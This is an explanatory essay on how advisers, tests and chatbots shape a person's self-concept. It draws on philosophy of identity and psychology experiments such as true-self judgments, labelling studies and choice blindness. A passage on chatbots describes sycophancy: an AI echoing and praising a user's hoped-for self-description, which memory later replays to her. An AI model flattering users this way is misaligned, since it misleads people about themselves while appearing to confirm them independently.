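# Self-concept and outside influence: when an adviser or a tool may shape who a person takes themselves to be

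## What is a self-concept, and how does it differ from personal identity?

A person's self-concept is what they believe about their own traits, abilities, values and roles, whether or not those beliefs are accurate. It includes large matters (being a loyal friend, being a Catholic, being bad with money) and small ones (being a poor sleeper). Nobody forms a self-concept without outside influence. Parents, teachers, friends and employers tell people what they are like, psychologists supply categories, and wristbands score their wearers' sleep. Many people now also ask chatbots about their character and choices. Psychologists study how people come to accept such descriptions, while philosophers ask what standards a self-description should meet and when it is reasonable to take someone else's word for it. Both lines of research help in deciding which ways of shaping another person's self-concept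 are acceptable, whether the adviser is a human or a machine.

Suppose Maya, a lawyer, is thinking of retraining as a nurse. Her sister tells her, "You are a carer, not a fighter." The same week, Maya reads that sentence in the results of an online personality test, and then again in a chatbot's reply when she describes her situation. Has she learned something about herself? How much weight should she give it in her decision? The answers depend on some distinctions that people often blur when they talk about "identity".

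### Two questions about identity

In *The Constitution of Selves* (first published in 1996), the philosopher Marya Schechtman (2018) starts from two people who ask "Who am I?" An amnesia victim wants to know which past life is hers, while a confused adolescent knows his past but wants to know what sort of person he is. Schechtman calls the amnesiac's problem the reidentification question: under what conditions is someone at one time the same person as someone at another? The adolescent's is the characterization question: which traits, experiences and actions properly belong to a person and help make them who they are?

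Most of the famous philosophy of personal identity concerns reidentification, or what makes someone the same person at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) traces the debate. John Locke, writing in the 1690s, held that a person is identical with whoever their consciousness reaches back to, which readers usually take to mean whoever's experiences they remember. Thomas Reid objected with the case of an old general who remembers being an officer but has forgotten stealing apples as a boy, though he remembered the theft when he was an officer. On Locke's account the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy, which is impossible. In the twentieth century, Derek Parfit worked with a repaired version of Locke's view, in which overlapping psychological connections of memory, intention, belief and character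 link a person's past and future. He argued that identity is not what matters in survival. If a surgeon could move each half of a brain into a different body, two people would wake up with an equal claim to be the original. One person cannot be two, so neither would be the original, but nearly everything worth wanting in survival would be preserved.

Maya isn't worried about any of this. If she becomes a nurse, friends may say after a few years that she is a different person, but they will mean that she has become a different sort of person, not that the lawyer has ceased to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* points out that asking whether someone is still the person she was assumes that she existed then and exists now. The two questions are related on Parfit's view, because his connections come in degrees and include similarity of character. A drastic enough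 change of character would therefore, on his view, weaken the tie between a person's earlier and later selves. Changing careers, or changing one's mind about what one is like, is nowhere near that drastic. Influence on a self-concept is a matter of characterization, so we can set aside the puzzles about brains and memory.

Philosophers ask the characterization question in two ways. In one version, a person's identity consists of the properties they *take* to define them, which are usually a small selection of all their properties and can change over time. Two people may both be philosophers, parents and cyclists, but only one may feel that cycling is part of who she is. A person may even be mistaken about having such a property. Being an emperor might be central to the identity of a man who wrongly believes he is Napoleon. The other version asks which traits really are the person's own, whatever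 they think, so this man would be wrong about his identity. Schechtman's own answer, that people constitute themselves partly through the stories they live by, falls between the two. The term "self-concept" avoids the ambiguity because it refers only to what a person believes about themselves, whether or not it is true.

### Being right about oneself, and being sure

The word "self" has so many meanings that researchers can use it without noticing that they mean different things, so a few narrower terms are more useful. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 human-computer interaction papers, found six overlapping conceptions of the self, including the self as a set of abilities and needs, as a performance for other people, and as a life story. Many of the papers never defined the term, so the reviewers had to infer its meaning from what each study measured.

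Suppose Maya is certain that she stays calm in an emergency, but she is wrong. Twice a client has collapsed in her office, and both times she stood there while a colleague had to take over. She remembers handling both incidents herself. Her self-concept on this point is confident and false. Suppose instead that Maya rang for the ambulance, cleared the room and kept the client talking, but remembers mainly that her hands shook. When anyone asks, she says she is probably not much use in a crisis, though she suspects she might be. Her suspicion is true, but she has hardly any confidence in it. A nursing school that selected applicants by how they rated their own composure would choose the first Maya over the second, even though the second copes better in an emergency.

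Self-knowledge is true and well-founded belief about oneself. The first Maya lacks it because her belief is false. The second Maya could have self-knowledge, since her evidence is good, but she gives that evidence so little weight that she can hardly use it. She has too little self-trust, which is a person's reliance on their own perception, memory, values and judgment. The first Maya has plenty of self-trust, but in this case it harms her.

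Confidence can also differ from accuracy in laboratory experiments. *AI-Mediated Self* describes an experiment by He and colleagues in which participants who overestimated their performance on reasoning tasks tended to rely too little on an AI system's advice, which worsened the human-AI pairs' performance. The review concludes that supporting someone's confidence is different from supporting an accurate view of their abilities. This distinction is easy to forget when a product's makers report that its users feel more capable.

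Maya could be mistaken about her own composure, even though people are the best authorities on themselves for some subjects. If she says that she has a headache, or that she intends to hand in her notice on Friday, it would be strange to ask for her evidence. Philosophers use the term first-person authority for the special standing a person has to say what they think, want or intend. Winokur's *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves* (2021) ties it to the special deference that other people owe a speaker, and tend to give, when she reports her current mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* describes it as a presumption that such reports are true.

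The presumption applies only to some self-knowledge. Cassam (2015) separates trivial self-knowledge, such as knowing that you believe you are wearing socks, from substantial self-knowledge, which concerns your character, emotions, aptitudes and values, and why you hold the attitudes you do. The trivial kind is easy to get and comes with special privileges. The substantial kind matters far more to people but has no such privileges, because it depends on evidence, which other people may have more of. Philosophers have nonetheless focused mostly on the trivial kind (review of Cassam's *Self-Knowledge for Humans*, *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*).

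Nearly everything in a self-concept that people would seek advice about is substantial in Cassam's sense. Maya has authority on whether she wants to leave the law, but "I stay calm in an emergency" is a claim about how she behaves, and the colleague who took over can judge it at least as well as she can. Values are harder to classify because they resemble wants but are also partly like traits. If Maya says that she cares more about comforting people than about winning, she has authority on what she feels now. But she is also implying something about how she has chosen over the years and will choose again, and her past choices could count against that claim.

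The last term, autonomy, means governing one's life by values and reasons that are one's own. Self-knowledge doesn't guarantee it. Maya could have an accurate picture of her temperament and still become a nurse only because her sister expects it. A person can also be autonomous while mistaken about herself. The first Maya is wrong about her composure, but she may be choosing nursing for reasons she has thought through and stands by. Autonomy also differs from *feeling* in control, although *AI-Mediated Self* puts real and felt control under one heading when it sorts the risks that researchers have raised. A person can feel entirely free while acting on an idea of herself that someone else planted.

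### Inform, interpret, make

An outside source can act on a person's self-concept in three ways. It can inform them of a fact about themselves, interpret what the facts mean about them, or make its description of them come true. The sentence that Maya keeps hearing can do any of these, and its wording doesn't show which.

Suppose Maya's sister means the remark as shorthand for things she has seen. Maya slept in a hospital chair for nine nights when their father was dying, and she let it pass when a partner at her firm took the credit for her work. If Maya had forgotten about the partner, or had never realised how few people would have stayed all nine nights, her sister would tell her something new by spelling out the remark. Whether her sister is right depends on facts that existed before she spoke.

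"A carer, not a fighter" goes beyond those facts, though. Someone else could look at the same two episodes and conclude that Maya fights hard for other people and never for herself. The episodes also don't support a contrast between caring and fighting, since a nurse who argues with a doctor over a patient's pain relief is doing both. The sister is interpreting, because she has chosen which episodes count and what contrast to sort them by. A good interpretation has to fit the facts, but more than one may fit.

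Now suppose that Maya, like many people, is both fairly tender and fairly combative, so her sister's sentence is no truer of her than its opposite. She believes it anyway. She passes a contested trial to a colleague and spends her Saturdays volunteering on a ward. She gets better at sitting with frightened people and worse at cross-examination, and after two years she no longer enjoys a fight. The sentence now describes her well, partly because her sister said it. This is a self-fulfilling description, a claim about a person that becomes true because the person comes to believe it and acts on it. If Maya had believed the sentence but gone on enjoying her trials as much as ever, her self-concept would have changed while the description stayed false.

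Lucy Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, makes a distinction similar to the one between informing and interpreting. She separates factual information about oneself from interpretations of that information, and both from the stories people tell about who they are and who they are becoming. (She uses "self-knowledge" only for the factual part, which is narrower than the usage here.) She adds that the three influence one another, and one of her examples comes close to making part of a self-concept. A video app registers that someone has watched some pottery clips and shows them more, until they regard a passing interest as part of who they are, even though no one ever told them they were a potter.

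The personality test is based only on the answers Maya ticked, so it cannot remind her of a night in the hospital. It does inform her by showing how her answers compare with other people's, which she could not have worked out by herself. The label at the top of the results page is an interpretation, and a rather thin one. In *What Do We Know When We Know a Person?*, the psychologist Dan McAdams argues that an adequate description of a person must include traits, but that traits alone give little more than a "psychology of the stranger". What people are striving for and how they cope belong to another level of description. Maya's sister knows a good deal about her at that level, and the test does not cover it. Even so, the test's label could lead to the same two years of Saturdays on the ward.

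### What the chatbot has to go on

A chatbot of the kind Maya consulted runs on a large language model. Developers train the model on enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, to respond helpfully in conversation. It generates a reply piece by piece, each a likely continuation of the text before it. Its only information about Maya is what she has typed or given it access to. The rest of its reply draws on patterns in what people have written about lawyers, nurses and career changes.

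Many chatbots also have a memory feature, which saves details from earlier conversations for the model to use in later replies. Osler imagines telling ChatGPT that she is trying to be a better sister, then asking it for ideas for a free weekend. It might suggest visiting her sister in London. Memory can also let a chatbot give a user some limited information about herself. It could point out, for instance, that Maya has mentioned her volunteering in most of her conversations since the spring and her cases hardly at all. That could be news to her, but it describes only what she chose to type. People may tell a chatbot about their troubles at work and save their triumphs for their friends, or do the reverse.

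Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, praise or validate its user beyond what the facts support. Osler attributes it to design, because developers build chatbots to be helpful and accommodating, which makes them very likely to flatter. When someone asks about herself, her question often contains the answer she is hoping for. If Maya writes, "I've always thought I was more of a carer than a fighter, does that sound right?", a sycophantic reply will repeat her own phrase, perhaps praising her honesty. If the memory feature then saves the phrase, it may turn up weeks later in answer to a different question, when she no longer remembers that it was hers.

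This affects how much Maya can rely on the agreement among all three sources. Three independent witnesses to an event provide much stronger evidence than one. But the test score and the chatbot's replies were both based on Maya's account of herself, so if that account is skewed, both will be skewed in the same direction. Only her sister has evidence that doesn't depend on that account, and her sister may have her own reasons for wanting a nurse in the family.

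## Is the self found, made, or made with other people?

Counting witnesses makes sense only if there is already a fact about the person for them to observe. If Maya already is a carer deep down, her sister may have noticed before she did. If Maya becomes a carer by committing herself to caring, her sister can encourage her, but there is no fact to report until Maya makes that commitment. And if a person's identity consists partly of what her family says about her, the sister's remark is itself a small part of Maya's identity. All three views have had serious defenders, and each gives a different account of what an outsider does when she tells someone who they are.

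### A true self to be found

People often talk as if the self is found. They go travelling to find themselves, and they say of a friend who has left a bad marriage that she is herself again. The psychotherapist Carl Rogers built a theory on the same idea. As Strohminger, Knobe and Newman describe it in *The True Self*, he claimed that a real self lies beneath each person's "false front", and that people become it when they fully experience the feelings they have at an organic level. On this view, a self-description is true if it matches the real self, which existed before anyone described it. A perceptive therapist or sister may see past the front and correct a person's mistaken view of herself.

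People clearly do have dispositions that others notice first, such as Maya's composure or her lack of it. But believers in a true self also claim that some of a person's actual traits and desires are more truly theirs than others. An addict may want the drug and also want to stay sober. Both desires are his, yet people tend to think that only one represents who he really is, which raises the question of how they decide which one.

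People seem to decide which self is someone's true self mostly by choosing the one they approve of. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) had participants read about people who had changed for better or worse, such as a man who became a loving father or a deadbeat one, and say whether the change came from the person's true self or from a "surface self". Participants attributed improvements to the true self more readily than deteriorations. In a second experiment, the changes had a political slant, so that liberals and conservatives would disagree about which were improvements. Each group tended to attribute the changes it favoured to the true self.

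Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both experiments with 803 Americans recruited online. The moral direction of a change accounted for 20% of the variation in people's choices between true and surface self, leaving other factors aside. This is still a large effect, though smaller than the original 39%. The match between a participant's politics and the slant of the change accounted for 35%, up from 4% in the original, where the evidence was thin because the margin of error reached down to zero. The 4% and 35% figures aren't strictly comparable, because Lee and Feldman changed the rating scale and let people call themselves independents, but the effect itself now looks solid.

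The same tendency appears when people judge their own true selves, and researchers have found it in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, as well as among self-confessed misanthropes. People who score high on psychopathy are an exception, because they give morality less weight when they judge whether someone is still the same person. Strohminger and colleagues take this to confirm the rule that people attribute to the true self whatever they themselves value.

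A conservative Christian who is attracted to men, but believes that acting on the attraction would be a sin, might ask a friend whether the attraction or the belief reflects his true self. Liberals tend to say the attraction does, while conservatives tend to say it doesn't. The facts about the man are the same either way, so the answer mainly reflects the friend's own values. If the friend said, "I think you should stop fighting it", the man would recognise a moral opinion and could argue with it. "That's the real you" expresses the same opinion as if it were an observation about him. He also has reason to take it seriously, because people find more meaning in satisfying a desire they assign to their true self than in satisfying one they consider peripheral. An adviser who persuades him about which desire is really his may therefore change what he finds worth doing.

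The friend also assumes that only one of the two can be real, but participants in these experiments did not always assume this. When they read about a man who approved of same-sex couples on principle but felt repelled by them, many counted both the principle and the repulsion as part of his true self.

Strohminger and colleagues conclude that the true self is a fiction, though perhaps a useful one. They argue that people disagree about it according to their values and believe in it against all the evidence, as when they insist that a thoroughly nasty man is good deep down. This conclusion goes further than the experiments support, because biased judgments about something don't show that it doesn't exist. People are badly biased about their own driving too, yet there are good and bad drivers. But an examiner can test someone's driving without asking for anyone's opinion of it, and nobody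 has produced a comparable test for the true self. Until somebody does, an adviser who claims to see another person's true self has a heavy burden of proof. The experiments are also limited because participants judged strangers from brief descriptions. A woman judging a sibling she has known for thirty years might rely less on her values because she has more evidence, or more on them because she has more at stake.

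### Becoming someone by committing

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that a person deciding how to act can step back from any desire and ask whether it gives her a reason to do anything. She can't tell from the strength of the desire, so she needs some conception of herself from which to answer. Korsgaard calls these conceptions practical identities, by which she means descriptions under which people value themselves, such as being someone's mother or a citizen of a particular country. A friend keeps a secret *because* she is a friend, and if she told it, she would feel that she had betrayed herself as well as the other person. A person makes such an identity her own by treating it as a source of reasons and acting on them.

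Maya can't avoid doing this, because she has only one body to act with. She cannot spend Monday morning both in court and on a ward. If she wants to do both, something has to settle which she does, and whatever repeatedly settles such conflicts will give her life whatever unity it has. *Narrative Integration, Fragmented Selves, and Autonomy* (Mackenzie and Poltera, 2010) quotes Korsgaard: "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead". In Marshall's interview *the constitution of selves locke and the person led view*, Schechtman describes Korsgaard as holding that a person has the unity of an agent, not of a thing.

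Someone who thinks the self is found would see Maya's nine nights at the hospital as evidence of a caring nature. For Korsgaard, those nights would help to make Maya a carer, provided she stayed because she took her father's need as a reason and not because leaving would have looked bad. If Maya called herself a carer but never went to any trouble for anyone, the description would be false.

An outsider can remind Maya of a commitment she is neglecting, or show her that two of her commitments conflict. But the outsider can't commit on Maya's behalf, and misleads her if she presents the matter as already settled. "You are a carer" may sound like a reason to stop deliberating, when Maya still has to decide how far to be one.

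Korsgaard's account fits values and roles much better than it fits abilities. Committing herself to staying calm may get Maya to take a first-aid course, but it won't make her calm, and people who need her in an emergency will care about the difference. Nor is it obvious that a commitment is Maya's own if her sister talked her into it. (Harry Frankfurt and others would ask whether she endorses it on reflection.)

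### A life as a story

A list of commitments doesn't show how the parts of a life fit together, so Schechtman turns to stories. She holds that a person creates her identity by understanding her life as an unfolding narrative, in which the past explains the present and both shape what she expects to come. One objection is that people's stories about themselves are notoriously unreliable, and telling heroic stories doesn't make anyone a hero. In *Morality is nothing but a story we tell ourselves*, Schechtman agrees that people are not simply whoever they say they are. In her book, she placed two constraints on the stories that can constitute an identity.

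Under the articulation constraint, a person must be able to explain why she acts, believes and feels as she does. She needn't think about her life as a whole, so long as she can account for parts of it when the occasion arises. Schechtman's example is a man whose behaviour towards his brother shows a hostility he is unaware of. The hostility is part of his story because it influences him, but it is less fully his than the parts he can explain.

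The reality constraint requires the story to fit the facts. It rules out delusions, gross factual errors and beliefs that no evidence could change. Mackenzie and Poltera apply it to Elyn Saks, a law professor with schizophrenia, who has believed during psychotic episodes that she killed thousands of people with her thoughts. The killings can't be part of her identity because they never happened. But she does suffer from delusions, and Mackenzie and Poltera argue that an accurate story of her life has to include that. She learned to manage the illness only once she stopped treating it as something foreign to her.

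An outsider can challenge a self-description under either of Schechtman's constraints, by pointing out that the facts were otherwise or by asking for an explanation. Suppose Maya adopts her sister's phrase, turns down a big trial, and can say when asked only that she is "not a fighter". That is a label, and Schechtman requires an explanation, such as "I watched what the last trial did to my marriage".

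Both constraints have critics. Hilde Lindemann, then writing as Hilde Nelson, objected that someone's identity isn't just a matter of what she knows about herself. The case of the hostile brother supports her objection, since his family might say that resentment is the most important thing about him. Mackenzie and Poltera think that Schechtman conflates identity with autonomy. The brother doesn't govern his resentment, because he can't reflect on it, but it is still central to who he is. Plantikow (2008), in *Surviving Personal Identity Theory*, attacks the reality constraint. She argues that Schechtman treats reality as self-evident, though people have to interpret it, and that she thereby excludes many people with psychiatric disabilities from full personhood. The point about interpretation is weak in the case of the mass murders but stronger in ordinary cases. When the partner took credit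 for Maya's work, for example, the facts fit both the reading that she "let it pass" and the reading that she was biding her time.

Schechtman later loosened the view by separating two kinds of narrative. To be a person, someone must recognise that she continues over time and that her past actions affect her present rights and responsibilities. To have the same *self* as before, she must also feel connected to those actions. After ten years as a nurse, Maya might feel no connection to the litigator she once was and still owe an apology to a client she let down back then.

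Paul Ricoeur's narrative view of the self starts from a distinction between sameness (*idem*), which includes the settled traits by which others recognise someone, and selfhood (*ipse*), which shows when a person keeps a promise even though her feelings have changed. A life story connects the two. According to *Narrative Identity, Psychoanalysis, and the Machine*, Freud interested Ricoeur less for his theory of the mind than for what happens in the consulting room, where a patient reworks her own story in the presence of somebody else. The outsider here is mainly a listener, although patients presumably expect the listener to have some effect on the story.

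### People without a story

Many people don't recognise themselves in any of this. In *Against Narrativity*, Strawson rejects the claims that people normally experience their lives as some sort of story and that they need to do so to live well. He distinguishes Diachronic people, who feel that the self they are now was there in the distant past and will be there in the distant future, from Episodic people, who have little or no such feeling, though they know they are the same human being. Strawson considers himself Episodic. He remembers the water rushing up as he fell out of a boat, but has no sense that this happened to the self who now remembers it. He isn't interested in what he has made of his life. His past matters to him only through its effects on how he is now, just as practice improves a musician's playing whether or not she remembers the sessions.

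Strawson denies that such people make worse friends. Montaigne, one of his examples, complained of a grotesquely bad memory and thought himself better at friendship than at anything else. Strawson also points out that he would not really be a person himself on the strong form of Schechtman's view.

Strawson also argues that storytelling damages self-understanding. He says people smooth and improve their pasts in the retelling, and cites research in which every conscious recall of a memory altered it. He infers that the more people tell stories about themselves, the further they are likely to drift from the truth. The research doesn't establish this, since an altered memory may be no less accurate, and Strawson himself distinguishes reshaping the past from falsifying it. Still, the family's account of the nine nights will probably become a little more flattering each Christmas.

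Mackenzie and Poltera again cite Saks in reply. During psychosis she couldn't order her experience in time and felt trapped in the present, and they take this to be what a truly Episodic life is like. The comparison is poor because Saks also couldn't filter out sights and sounds or tell delusion from reality, whereas Strawson makes plans and keeps his friends. Their better argument is that anyone who can make plans and keep friends must already connect his past, present and future. But Strawson could accept that, because such a basic connection is much less than a life story.

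*Spectator to One's Own Life* raises a different objection, that Strawson's argument rests on his own report of his experience. One honest report could in principle refute a claim about all human beings, but Strawson is an authority only on how his life feels to him. Whether he actually lives without a story is a substantial matter in Cassam's sense, and his friends might know better than he does. Lukić (2024) accepts that there are exceptions to the narrative view but thinks they are very few, so on this account Strawson limits the view without replacing it.

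The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Mackenzie and Poltera claim only that a self-narrative works in the background, organising how someone makes sense of what she does. She doesn't have to see her life as a story. Strawson allows that self-understanding may involve "form-finding", a tendency to look for patterns in one's life. A narrative theory that requires so little avoids his objection, but it is then hard to see why it should be called narrative. Strawson's warning to advisers still applies. Someone who can't say how her career change fits into the story of her life may still know her own mind, and if an adviser keeps asking for a story, she may make one up.

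### Made with others

Schechtman says that children learn to narrate themselves largely by going over shared memories with other people. Charles Taylor argued in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992) that other people's involvement in shaping the self never ends. People learn from others the languages in which they describe themselves. They work out who they are in dialogue with what the important people in their lives want to see in them, and sometimes in a struggle against it. The dialogue with a parent can continue in a person's mind long after the parent has died. People therefore need recognition from one another, and a society that shows some of its members a demeaning picture of themselves can injure them, because they may come to believe it.

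In *Holding and Letting Go*, Lindemann describes a person's identity as a tissue of stories and fragments of stories, some her own and some other people's. Others "hold" her in her identity when they treat her according to the stories by which they make sense of her. Lindemann's sister Carla is the extreme case. According to the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Carla was probably unable to form any conception of herself, so all the stories in her identity came from others. Her family treated her as a person, and for Lindemann that made her one. People may need to be held in this way again in later life. In *Holding One Another (Well, Wrongly, Clumsily) in a Time of Dementia*, Lindemann argues that close relatives have a special responsibility to hold on to the identity of someone who can no longer do it for herself.

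Families can also hold someone badly, by treating a grown woman as the baby of the family or refusing to believe that a brother's conversion is serious. Holding someone well includes letting go of stories that no longer fit her. The worst damage comes from stories that a whole society tells about a group, which Lindemann calls master narratives. Her earlier work describes how they do harm, both when other people use them to decide what members of the group may do and when the members come to believe them. One such story is that women are naturally caring and not naturally combative. Maya's sister may never have thought about it, but it could help explain why she so easily sorted Maya's life into caring and fighting, and why Maya so easily agreed.

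If other people's stories help to make Maya who she is, it is hard to say on what grounds she could reject one. She can't appeal to a self that existed before the stories, since on this view there wasn't one. If a woman's family, employer and church all told her that she was born to serve, she would seem to be mistaken if she said that she wasn't.

Taylor and Lindemann can reply that learning a language from other people doesn't settle what one goes on to say in it, and a person can use that language to contradict those who taught her. Most people also hear from more than one group. Lindemann's remedy for a master narrative is a counterstory, which people often build with others who have suffered from the same narrative. A person's actions also provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's story. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece observes that actions are important criteria for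 judging whether her self-conception is accurate, and they can count against her family's conception of her just as well. If the woman supposedly born to serve has been quietly running the parish accounts for ten years, that work is evidence against her family's view.

This last check is weakest where people most need it. If nobody ever let her near the accounts, her actions will fit the story because the story has limited what she could do. She would then have to say that she could have been otherwise, or that she doesn't want to live like this, and neither claim describes how others have held her. The Philosophers' Magazine notes that Lindemann distinguishes good holding from bad by whether it lets people flourish in their authentic identities, but "authentic" is the word in dispute. Lindemann is persuasive about how identities come about and how other people harm them. But to say which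 stories a person may throw out, Lindemann has to borrow Schechtman's requirement that stories fit the facts and Korsgaard's thought that the person herself must decide what to stand by.

Osler discusses what the philosopher Regina Fabry calls narrative gaslighting, in which someone undermines another person's confidence that she can give a reliable account of her own life. Maya could have good reason to reject her sister's description and still accept it, because she no longer trusts her own judgment.

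### Maya's sentence on each view

Suppose first that the self is found. If "a carer, not a fighter" describes how Maya tends to behave, then it is true if she reliably looks after people and backs away from conflict. Her sister is a good judge of the caring, but a barrister who has spent three days opposing Maya in court is a better judge of the fighting. If the phrase instead describes what Maya is deep down, nothing the barrister saw could count against it, because the sister could always reply that the courtroom Maya was a front. The sister would then mainly be telling Maya that she prefers the caring Maya to the courtroom one.

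For Korsgaard, the sentence can be true only so far as Maya makes it true, by treating other people's need as a reason even when acting on it requires sacrifice, and by really giving up fighting as a way of getting things done. Nobody else can make that decision for her, but other people can see whether she sticks to it, and they may realise that she hasn't before she admits it.

Schechtman would ask whether the sentence helps Maya explain her life and whether the explanation fits what happened. Suppose that a week after the partner took the credit, Maya went to the head of the firm and had her name put back on the work, but never mentioned it at home. Her sister's best example of Maya not fighting would then be an example of her fighting discreetly. Maya is the only one in the family who can correct the story, but she can't keep the old version just because she has grown fond of it. Strawson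 would set aside the hospital and the partner and ask what she is like now.

On Lindemann's view, the sentence may already be partly true because the family acts on it. They call Maya when somebody is ill, but they call a cousin when somebody has to shout at the insurance company. They have good grounds for saying she is the carer of the family because they keep giving her that role. If Maya reminds them that she argued for two days to get their father a bed on that ward, and they call her the next time they need help with the insurers, the sentence will become a little less true.

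## How do other people's views of someone become that person's own?

Maya's family could phone her every time somebody fell ill without Maya thinking of herself as a carer. She might conclude only that she lives nearest the hospital. Their view becomes part of her self-concept only if she takes it up somehow, and psychologists have described several ways this happens. She may guess what her family thinks of her and agree with it, or accept a label that someone gives her. She may infer what she is like from what she has been doing. She may also grow into the person that those close to her treat her as. The evidence for these processes is patchy. Some of the best-known results come from small or old experiments, and one did not replicate when other researchers tested it on thousands of people.

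### Guessing what others think

*Self Concept* recounts that William James wrote in 1890 about a person's image in the eyes of his own "set", and that James Mark Baldwin argued a few years later that the self and the other arise together. The sociologist Charles Horton Cooley developed this into a theory in 1902, comparing other people to a looking glass. For example, Maya imagines how she comes across to her sister, then imagines what her sister thinks of that, and feels proud or embarrassed. George Herbert Mead added that people learn to take the viewpoint of their community as well as that of particular individuals, so Maya can sense what people in general would think of her even when she is alone. Psychologists call this process reflected appraisal.

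Maya might be wrong about what others think of her, though. In 1979, Shrauger and Schoeneman reviewed studies that compared people's self-descriptions with other people's opinions of them. The self-descriptions agreed fairly well with what people *believed* others thought of them, but showed no consistent agreement with what others actually thought.

People guess badly partly because friends and colleagues seldom say outright that someone is dull or disorganised, and this politeness makes the guess too kind. Shrauger and Schoeneman did find that people's self-concepts agree with how they think others see them, but this may be because people assume that others share their view of themselves. If Maya already thinks she is poor at cross-examination, she will probably assume that the opposing barrister thinks so too. Her self-concept would then match her idea of his opinion, although he had no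 influence on her. Kenny and DePaulo largely supported this explanation in a 1993 review, concluding that people work out how others see them mainly from how they see themselves. People had a reasonable idea of the impression they made in general, but were much worse at telling which acquaintance thought what.

Cooley may still be right about some people, such as small children or a newcomer to a job who has no settled view of how good she is at it. To test this, researchers have to change what people hear about themselves and see whether their views of themselves change, because comparing opinions at a single moment can't show whether one shaped the other.

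### Telling people what they are like

In the classic experiment of this kind, Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975, *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*) tried to get fifth graders (aged about ten) to stop littering and to clean up after others. One group heard repeatedly that they *were* neat and tidy people, another that they *should be*, and a control group heard neither. The first group improved considerably more than the second. One plausible reason is that telling a child that she should be tidy implies that she isn't yet, while telling her that she is tidy gives her a reputation to keep up.

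A second study applied the same idea to mathematics. Macmillan's *Effect of attribution compared with persuasion*, a textbook figure drawn from the data, shows that second graders who were repeatedly told they were good at maths improved their scores more than children in the other conditions. The researchers tested both age groups again several weeks after the first tests and found that the effect lasted.

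Textbooks tend to skip the limits of these results. In the litter study, each treatment went to a single class, so a quirk of one class or its teacher could account for some of the difference. Counting wrappers in a wastebasket also doesn't show what the children believed. They may have come to think of themselves as tidy, or they may have just enjoyed the compliment and wanted more.

In 2011, Bryan and colleagues reported that a much smaller intervention could work on adults. They gave people a ten-question survey before an election. One version asked how important it was to them "to be a voter", and the other "to vote". The noun was meant to make voting a matter of what sort of person one is. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016) summarise the results in *Subtle linguistic cues may not affect voter behavior*. Among 88 Californians in the 2008 presidential election, 95.5% of those who got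 the noun version voted, against 81.8% of those who got the verb. Among 214 people in New Jersey the following year, the figures were 89.9% and 79.0%. These effects are very large for a change of wording. In earlier research, the best telephone campaigns, in which volunteers made live calls, had raised turnout by an average of 2.9 percentage points.

Gerber and colleagues had professional callers put the same two sets of questions to 4,468 registered voters in Michigan, Missouri and Tennessee during the four days before the 2014 primaries. Turnout was 30.1% among people who heard the noun ("be a voter") and 31.1% among those who heard the verb ("vote"). Given the margin of error, the noun's advantage could be at most about two points. Turnout was lower after either set of questions than after a much shorter, ordinary reminder to vote. People who heard the noun did give warmer answers on seven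 of the ten questions, so the wording changed what they said about voting but not whether they voted.

*Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues* (Gerber, Huber and Fang, 2020) reports a further replication, which again found no effect. It was designed to be closer to the psychology of the original study, because Gerber and colleagues' earlier replication had used the telephone instead of the internet and studied primaries instead of general elections, which might have explained its different result. Bryan and colleagues' original samples were as small as 88 and 214, so the most likely explanation is that they mistook a chance difference for a real one.

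This doesn't refute Miller and colleagues, because the two labels were very different. The Californians only came across the word "voter" once, in a few questions from strangers, while the schoolchildren were repeatedly told what they were like by adults they knew. Maya's case is closer to the schoolchildren's, since her sister says outright that she is a carer and will probably say it again. But nobody seems to have tested the classroom result on anything like the scale of the voting studies, and what happened with those studies is a good reason not to rely on it too heavily.

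### Inferring it from one's own behaviour

An outsider can also change someone's self-concept without describing her. According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, developed in the 1960s and 1970s, people often learn about their own attitudes as an observer would, by looking at what they do and under what circumstances. If Maya feels strong revulsion at the thought of another trial, she doesn't need to infer anything. But when her feelings are weak or mixed, she is in much the same position as someone watching her. She notices that she has spent every Saturday on a ward without being paid or made to go, and she concludes that this kind of work must matter to her.

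If Bem is right, getting a person to do something small should change how she sees herself, and so what she does later. Salespeople and charities rely on something similar when they ask for a small favour before a large one, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door technique. Scott tested the technique in a field experiment, reported in *Modifying socially-conscious behavior the foot-in-the-door technique* (1977). It worked, but the results gave only modest support to the theory behind it. People who have done one favour may do another because they now see themselves as helpful, or because refusing has become awkward.

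A cleaner way to test Bem's idea is to deceive people about what they did. Johansson, Hall and colleagues did this with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed participants the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants spotted the swap at the time in only 13% of 354 trials. Even when the faces looked quite different and participants had taken as long as they liked, the figure was no higher than 27%. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

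Participants then explained choices they had not made, and independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some of the reasons could not have been the true ones, because they mentioned features found only in the face the person had not chosen. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving an account that has no basis in what happened while believing it to be true.

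Participants may notice the swap more often than they report it, though. In three experiments, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found that people report it more often when the experimenter seems unreliable (*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*). That would make sense if some participants suspect a problem but assume the mistake is theirs or decide not to object. In Argentina, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) altered people's answers to political questions and found that they were less confident in the altered answers even when they raised no objection (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*). But politeness can't fully explain choice blindness. *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* describes an online experiment in which people still claimed options they had not chosen,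 although the researchers had told them to watch for false feedback.

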